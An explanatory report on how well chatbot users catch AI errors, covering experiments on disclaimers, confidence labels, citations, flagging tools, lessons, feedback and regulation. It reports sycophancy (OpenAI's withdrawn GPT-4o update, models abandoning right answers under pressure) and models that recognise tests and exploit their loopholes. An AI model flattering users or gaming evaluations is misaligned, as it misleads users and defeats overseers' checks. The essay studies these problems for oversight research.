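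Knowing which party the training data favour does not help anyone judge whether an argument about rent control is sound. The political warning also had a drawback, because the chatbot was defending the economists' consensus and people who resisted it mostly kept their misconception. Among participants who had held their misconception strongly, 34.4 per cent completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1 per cent after the strongest warning.

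### Disclaimers, confidence labels and citations

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears with both right and wrong answers, so it can't help users decide which answers to check. It can only raise their estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong, and it may not do that. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 adults read a chatbot's advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor.

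The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. It slightly lowered perceived objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had read, though excluding them did not change the results. Because the advice was correct, the experiment could not test whether a disclaimer helps people catch errors.

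Confidence labels could do more, because they can vary from answer to answer. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

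| Average perceived accuracy, 1 to 5 | |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers marked high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked low confidence | 3.62 |

The label therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. A low-confidence label lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so it made people more doubtful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even if every right answer had carried a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, and people had responded to the labels in the same way, the difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers would have been only about 0.3 points instead of 0.15.

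Participants may not have understood the labels. In interviews, some people thought "85 per cent confident" meant that the answer had an 85 per cent chance of being right, and others thought it meant that 85 per cent of the answer was accurate. The experiment measured opinions, and Warren and colleagues did not record whether a low-confidence label led anyone to look for the right answer. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust in the chatbot.

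Citations can make checking seem unnecessary, even though they are meant to make it easier. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT whatever they liked. Some answers came with one or five citations, and for some participants these were random links taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones.

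Participants inspected the citations for only 9.8 per cent of the answers that had any. They gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they inspected, either because they checked answers they already doubted or because the links disappointed them.

### Alerts about particular answers

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that flags suspicious chatbot answers as people use the chatbot. The test lasted two weeks and involved 45 heavy users of ChatGPT or Claude. After each answer, a second AI model, normally from a different company, checked for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week, the tool recorded its findings without showing them. In the second, users saw a coloured marker and could read what the problem was.

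After using the tool, 44 of the 45 participants said it had made them more aware of potential harms. They also rated chatbots' answers as slightly less correct (3.87 on a five-point scale, down from 4.07), but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed.

Users' behaviour changed less than their awareness. After an answer with a problem, they challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source in 8.7 per cent of cases in the first week and 10.8 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the survey, they reported doing less of all five kinds of checking and questioning, but only the fall in seeking alternative viewpoints was statistically significant. These comparisons are between two different weeks, with no control group, and the chat records would not show someone looking up a fact elsewhere.

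One likely reason for the weak response is that the tool flagged so much, about 44 per cent of answers in the second week. Users also rated a third of the alerts they assessed as unhelpful. Consider again the user who thinks her assistant is wrong 4 per cent of the time, and for whom a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 8.3 per cent. Suppose that a tool flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she expects it to flag 24 wrong ones and 384 right ones, so the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is

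24 ÷ (24 + 384) = 5.9 per cent

She would still see no reason to check. To change her mind, the tool would have to flag wrong answers about 2.2 times as often as right ones. If she knew her assistant was wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same flag would raise the chance of an error to 14.3 per cent, and she should check. So misplaced confidence in her assistant can also make her ignore a useful alert.

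Alerts can also reassure people about unflagged answers. One participant in the study felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". If the user in the example had been checking all 1,000 answers and now checked only the 420 flagged ones, she would find 36 errors instead of 60. She would still save more time overall (900 minutes instead of 600), because she would skip 580 checks. So a tool can be worth having even if it leads a careful user to catch fewer errors.

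### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. About half the students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction.

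| | Lesson | General introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Discernment | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant for accepting right recommendations but not for accepting wrong ones. The sample is too small to establish that the lesson made students worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but the results show no sign of improvement. The students who read the lesson still thought they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

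Many of the students who rejected a wrong recommendation may not have found the error. They then chose from a short list that excluded ChatGPT's answer, and were correct only 22 times out of 69, about as often as if they had guessed. A lesson on how language models work may make students suspicious of ChatGPT's answers, but it does not teach them the mathematics they need to tell which ones are wrong.

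Encouraging distrust has also had poor results. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI whose quality they lowered during the experiment. Telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Other lessons and reminders have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text that made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. They report the same result for the reminders to verify tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which would mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop for school pupils improved their answers in a science task and their judgement of whether those answers were correct.

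The Estonian lesson took students only about three and a half minutes longer to read than the general introduction. The workshop may have done better because it was longer, but the tasks also differed, and a short text has sometimes been enough. Practice may also matter, since it was part of the lessons that narrowed the self-other gap in Chen and Chiu's experiment, although that was a change in belief rather than in how well people caught errors.

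### Feedback on earlier answers

People might judge their assistant better if they found out afterwards which of its answers were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in several experiments with American students. In the third experiment, 420 students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability by themselves. Many of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. (The rest saw only a one-line hint.)

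In the first four discussions the assistant was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others did not. In the fifth, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had originally got right, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The table shows how many students changed to the wrong answer:

| Assistant's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
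|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not become more careful with an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, since the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. With feedback, far fewer of them accepted a fifth wrong answer. But when the assistant had been right, feedback appears to have made students more likely to accept the wrong answer that followed, because they had learned to trust it.

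Feedback on a few answers may do little to help users catch rare errors. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, it has an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴) of getting four answers in a row right. Most people who received feedback on four answers would therefore learn only that their assistant is reliable. That is accurate and useful, but it may make them more likely to miss the occasional mistake.

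An earlier experiment in the series shows that people's opinion of an assistant may have little effect on what they do. This time 128 students received no feedback, and the last discussion was about a question they were unsure of. They noticed that the bad assistant was wrong more often than the good one, rating its frequency of error at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the good one. Yet they accepted the last answer 89 per cent of the time from the bad assistant and 90 per cent from the good one.

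Participants in these experiments got feedback on every answer, right or wrong. Another approach is to plant occasional errors in a chatbot's answers, then show users the ones they missed. Experiments that do this with chatbots are hard to find. In the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, a similar method mainly helped people find targets like the added ones. If chatbot users learned the same way, practice with invented quotations might not help them spot a wrong dose.

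Feedback is also harder to get outside a laboratory. As Jones and colleagues point out, people often ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and have several causes.

### Thinking before accepting the answer

Two experiments with financial incentives suggest that lack of effort is only part of why people miss errors. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People with access to it answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly. Paying for correct answers raised this to 16 per cent, still below the 27 per cent that people without the AI got right. In the emissions experiment, a bonus made no consistent difference.

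Users could also answer a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this among the remedies for overreliance researchers have studied, along with delaying the AI's advice. It also notes that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect people from its errors. The students in Jones's experiments and the physicians in Chanda's dermatology study all answered first, and some still gave up a correct answer when the AI's was wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so neither shows how much answering first helped.

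Prompting users to think harder has had modest results in writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people received different prompts meant to make them think critically as they reviewed an AI's plans and drafts, some with planted errors. The prompts produced few statistically significant differences in how often people accepted a faulty draft.

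A more drastic remedy is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared showing people a model's two best answers with having them answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy over no help by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

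According to the paper, this is a sign of overreliance, which the approach with hidden answers avoided. But when the model was wrong, people who worked on the smaller parts did not do significantly better than the others. When it was right, they did 25.1 points worse, so they avoided overreliance mainly by losing the benefit of its right answers.

Showing users the AI's evidence but hiding its conclusion looks more promising. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an assistant that helped people judge whether statements were true, in cases where the AI was not very confident. When people saw only the evidence, they became more accurate if the AI's conclusion was right. If it was wrong, their accuracy changed by 2.5 points, which was not significant. No other kind of help tested improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

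The participants' task was to judge statements, so they had to reach a conclusion anyway. Most people ask a chatbot a question because they want it to reach the conclusion for them. A chatbot that offered only evidence might help them catch more errors, but they could easily switch to one that gave them the answer.

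## Which errors users can be relied on to catch and who must catch the rest

How far users can be relied on to catch a chatbot's error depends on whether they have the information needed to recognize it. For example, a chatbot drafting a complaint about a faulty kettle may get the order number wrong and misstate the law on refunds. The customer will probably notice the wrong number, which nobody at the company behind the chatbot could catch, but will probably miss the legal mistake, which a consumer lawyer would spot at once.

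### Who is in a position to see an error

| Error | Example | Who could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the user's facts or aims | A letter names the wrong landlord | The user |
| Fails visibly in use | A program crashes | The user |
| Plausible but outside the user's knowledge | A wrong notice period | An expert, or a user with a good source |
| Slanted selection | Only the arguments for one side, all true | Someone who knows what is missing |
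| Flattery | Support in a quarrel the user started | Someone who hears the other side |
| Visible only across many conversations | Lower suggested salaries for women than for men | The provider, or a researcher who runs many comparisons |

Users can miss errors they are well placed to see. The writers in Röttger's experiment knew their own opinions better than anyone, but most left the AI's exaggerated version unchanged. Extra care helps much less with the errors lower in the table than with errors like these. Participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that required understanding the rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

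Flattery is hard to recognise within one conversation because the user sees only the reply to one side of the story. To compare replies to both sides, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. With no special instructions given to the model, both parties got the reply that they were not in the wrong in 24.6 per cent of the conflicts. Each party would have seen only a supportive answer that might well have been right.

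In another test, the model assessed arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user such as "I really like" this. When an AI judge saw a difference in tone, the assessment that followed the remark was more positive 94.7 per cent of the time. A user who says she likes her poem therefore can't tell how much of the praise is due to the poem. Users could ask again without the remark, or retell a quarrel from the other person's side, but they would have to suspect flattery first. A provider can run thousands of such comparisons without suspecting any particular answer.

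### User ratings as oversight

Besides users' reports of specific errors, providers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and compare how much people like different versions of a model. If users approve of good answers and disapprove of bad ones, ratings could work as a low-effort form of user oversight.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is a well-known warning against relying on users to catch errors. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

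Users' own approval was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, and this update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

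The case against ratings is somewhat weaker than this suggests. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also realized within two days of the full release that something was wrong, partly because of user feedback. Perhaps users noticed because they had used the old version for months and could compare the new one with it.

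Naveed and Fain's experiment shows more directly how much users' approval of a chatbot can differ from its reliability. They compared four versions of the same model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no added instructions. They tested each version on factual questions, including a set on which a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

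| | Objective | No instructions | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Right answers after repeated pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | — | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Perceived respect, compared with objective | — | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |

The objective version was the most reliable under pressure but the least popular, and people trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary model. It seems more worrying for oversight that the ratings did not reliably distinguish the ordinary model from the strongly agreeable one, which gave up nearly all its right answers when someone challenged them.

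However, participants never saw the factual questions, and the topics they discussed had no correct answer, so the experiment does not show that anyone preferred an answer they knew to be wrong. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to disagree, and participants may have disliked the tone. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ reliably between versions. On such an easy task, the objective version's candour may have brought little benefit to offset its lower ratings.

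A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows when ratings would favour the more accurate assistant. Suppose a user is mistaken in 20 of 100 conversations. A candid assistant corrects her and an agreeable one does not. She approves of 90 per cent of the answers that agree with her and 60 per cent of the corrections. The approval rates are then

candid: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent

agreeable: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 90 per cent

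Now suppose she discovers a share r of the agreeable assistant's wrong answers before rating them, and approves of only 10 per cent of those she discovers. Its approval rate falls to 90 − 16r per cent. This is below 84 per cent only if she discovers more than three in eight of the wrong answers (r > 0.375), but people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it.

Asking users later should help with errors that come to light. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Later feedback would catch the wrong notice period once the landlord objects. It would help less with a quarrel in which the user never learns that she was unfair, because r stays near zero however long the provider waits.

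### What users are told to do

For years, ChatGPT has shown the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." near the message box. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI went further and told users not to treat the output as "a sole source of truth" and to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it. These instructions are sensible, but they leave users to work out where to check.

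Most users seem to accept responsibility for checking chatbots' answers. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 89.5 per cent of users said checking answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but 70.1 per cent said they checked only sometimes, rarely or never. F-Secure sells protection against online risks, so it has some interest in finding such a gap. Users could also accept responsibility without checking regularly if they use chatbots mainly for questions that hardly matter.

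The most common reason users gave for not checking was having no reliable source to check against (37.5 per cent), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4 per cent). Only 19.2 per cent said that checking took too long. A disclaimer telling people to check doesn't help those who have no reliable source. Among those who did check, one in five asked the same chatbot again, which may only repeat the error.

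### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable the overseers to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override or stop the system.

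Article 14 therefore does more than tell people to be careful, but it applies only to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". That could include an employee who reviews an automated ranking of job applicants, but not a tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease, because nobody has assigned her to oversee anything. The Act also doesn't treat her as a deployer, its term for a person or organisation using an AI system under their own authority, because the definition excludes personal use.

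For one use, remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many errors as individuals, but those crews worked together. Separate checks could catch more errors, unless both reviewers are convinced by the same false matches.

Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment also weakened a duty on organisations that provide or deploy AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

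| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations support their staff's AI literacy | Applies, in weaker form |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbot providers tell people they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers make high-risk systems possible to oversee | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
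| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators disclose that the chatbot is not human, if people could be misled | Applies since 1 January 2026 |

The disclosure rule is the part of the AI Act that reaches ordinary chatbot users. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice will help people "calibrate their trust in the content". This seems optimistic, because a similar label did not reduce persuasion in the British experiment.

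California's SB 243 has a similar limit. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). Operators must tell people that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

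Neither SB 243 nor Article 50 requires a provider to say how often its chatbot's answers are wrong. But California's legislature did not leave it to users to notice the risk of suicide and self-harm. Under SB 243, operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol for conversations about these subjects. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that, under a further law signed in September 2026, operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act.

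### Whether users should answer for what they accept

Someone who signs a contract or publishes an article is normally responsible for it, whoever wrote the first draft. Arguably, the same should hold for someone who uses a chatbot's answer. The user chose to ask, knows what is at stake, and decides whether to act. The provider often can't tell whether a question about drug doses comes from a nurse or a novelist. If providers were responsible for every mistake, they might refuse useful questions or fill every reply with warnings. And when a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the judge and the other side need someone to hold responsible.

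This argument is strong where the user has the relevant knowledge or has taken on a professional duty. It is weaker elsewhere, because making people responsible for an error does not enable them to see it. Blame may not work much better as an incentive than the bonus did in the emissions experiment. Users who have no reliable source to check an answer against can follow the instruction to check only by not using the answer. That may be the right choice for a serious medical or legal question, but a provider that advertises its chatbot for such questions can hardly expect users to make that choice.

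### Whether oversight rules excuse faulty systems

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a more radical objection to relying on human oversight. In a 2022 article, he surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that the evidence showed people could not do what the policies expected of them. In his view, the policies made matters worse, because having a human reviewer made faulty systems seem safe to adopt and gave agencies and suppliers someone else to blame.

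His argument concerns officials, but chatbot disclaimers could work the same way. A company can release a model that makes plausible mistakes, tell users to check, and treat each uncaught error as the user's failure to check. European law may create a similar pressure in the workplace. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how far the person overseeing it followed the provider's instructions.

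*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, a Californian bill that would ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill still awaited the governor's decision in mid-September. If employers relied primarily on such a system, a human would have to "corroborate" its output. A manager who investigates the case independently could save a worker's job, but one who reads the system's reasons and finds them convincing may simply approve the decision.

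The best reply to Green is that human reviewers sometimes catch the error, as the dermatology physicians in Chanda's study often did, and that without a reviewer, nobody could stop a wrong decision in an individual case. Oversight under Article 14 is also not a substitute for a sound system, because high-risk systems must still meet the Act's other requirements.

Green's proposal holds up fairly well against this reply. An agency could still use human oversight, but it would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan. This would take time and could delay systems that make fewer mistakes than the officials they assist. The proposal would also distinguish the dermatologists, who had relevant expertise and gave their own answer first, from a clerk with thirty seconds per case.

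Under the AI Act, organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest need not label it if it has had human review or editorial control. The Commission says this review must be a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and it excludes checks of spelling or form. Few chatbot users could meet that standard for the questions they most need help with.

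### Whether providers and testers should carry the main load

Providers can correct an error once for everybody, run the comparisons that individual users can't, and decide whether to release a model. In F-Secure's report, the researcher Amel Bourdoucen argues that a system that can sound confident when wrong should have to show its uncertainty, because asking people to be more careful won't fix the problem. Independent testers are also useful because a provider has little incentive to publicise its product's faults or to make the product less pleasant to use.

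But outside checking is expensive, and the expense grows quickly for rare faults. If a fault affects a share f of answers and testers read n answers at random, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction f of answers, testers have to check about 3 ÷ f answers. For a fault in one answer in 1,000, that means 3,000 answers, or 150 hours at three minutes each. For a fault in one answer in 100,000, it means 15,000 hours. Testers can reduce the work by concentrating on dangerous subjects or using other AI models to pick out suspicious answers, but then they may miss faults they did not think to look for. A widely used chatbot would still expose many people to the rarer fault every day, and a few of their reports could alert the provider with much less work.

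The calculation also assumes that testers recognise a fault when they see it, but they often lack the facts to do so. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a letter to a landlord is polite and legally sound without knowing that the tenant has already paid the rent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. OpenAI's standard tests in 2025 missed flattery because none of them checked for it.

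These are good reasons to keep users involved, but not to make them mainly responsible for catching errors. Users can supply facts about their own case, notice visible failures and report rare faults. None of this makes them better at recognising a wrong drug dose or a one-sided list of arguments, so if a provider relies on users to catch errors like those, in practice nobody is checking for them.

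### Counting the errors that users catch

A provider or employer that relies on users to catch errors could plant some and measure how many they catch. An employer might insert 50 errors into the AI drafts its staff review over a month, record which ones they correct, and remove the rest before a draft goes out. Evans and colleagues did something similar with mammograms.

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many genuine ones get through. Software testers call the method error seeding. If reviewers find s of S planted errors, and also find n genuine ones, the estimated total of genuine errors is

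N = n × S ÷ s

If staff catch 30 of the 50 planted errors and 12 genuine ones, their estimated catch rate is 60 per cent. That suggests there were 20 genuine errors, of which they missed 8. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be between 46 and 74 per cent, so staff could have missed as few as 4 genuine errors or as many as 14.

The larger risk is planting the wrong kind of error. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips and 31 per cent of conceptual errors. If the planted errors were simple slips, the genuine ones were conceptual, and staff caught each kind at those rates, staff who found 12 genuine errors would seem to have missed about 3 when they had missed about 27. An employer should therefore plant errors that the system has actually made, and report the results separately for wrong facts, misapplied rules and omissions.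 It should also count how many correct passages staff changed needlessly.

Planting errors also makes them more common than usual. Becker's letter-search experiments suggest that this would make people more alert, so the result would probably overstate how well they normally catch errors. The employer could plant fewer errors over a longer period, or plant them permanently and benefit from the extra vigilance.

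A provider can't plant errors in the public's conversations in the same way, since nobody should get a false answer about their medication as part of a test. It could recruit volunteers, stick to harmless subjects and reveal each error immediately. Or it could look at conversations in which a later check found a genuine error and count how often the user objected. Elangovan and colleagues' browser tool recorded something close to this. The provider would also have to ask some of those users whether they had looked the answer up elsewhere.

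Whoever runs such a test could also ask people beforehand how many of ten planted errors they expect to catch, and how many they expect their colleagues to catch. If people predict eight for themselves and five for their colleagues, and the average turns out to be five, they judged their colleagues correctly but overestimated themselves by three.
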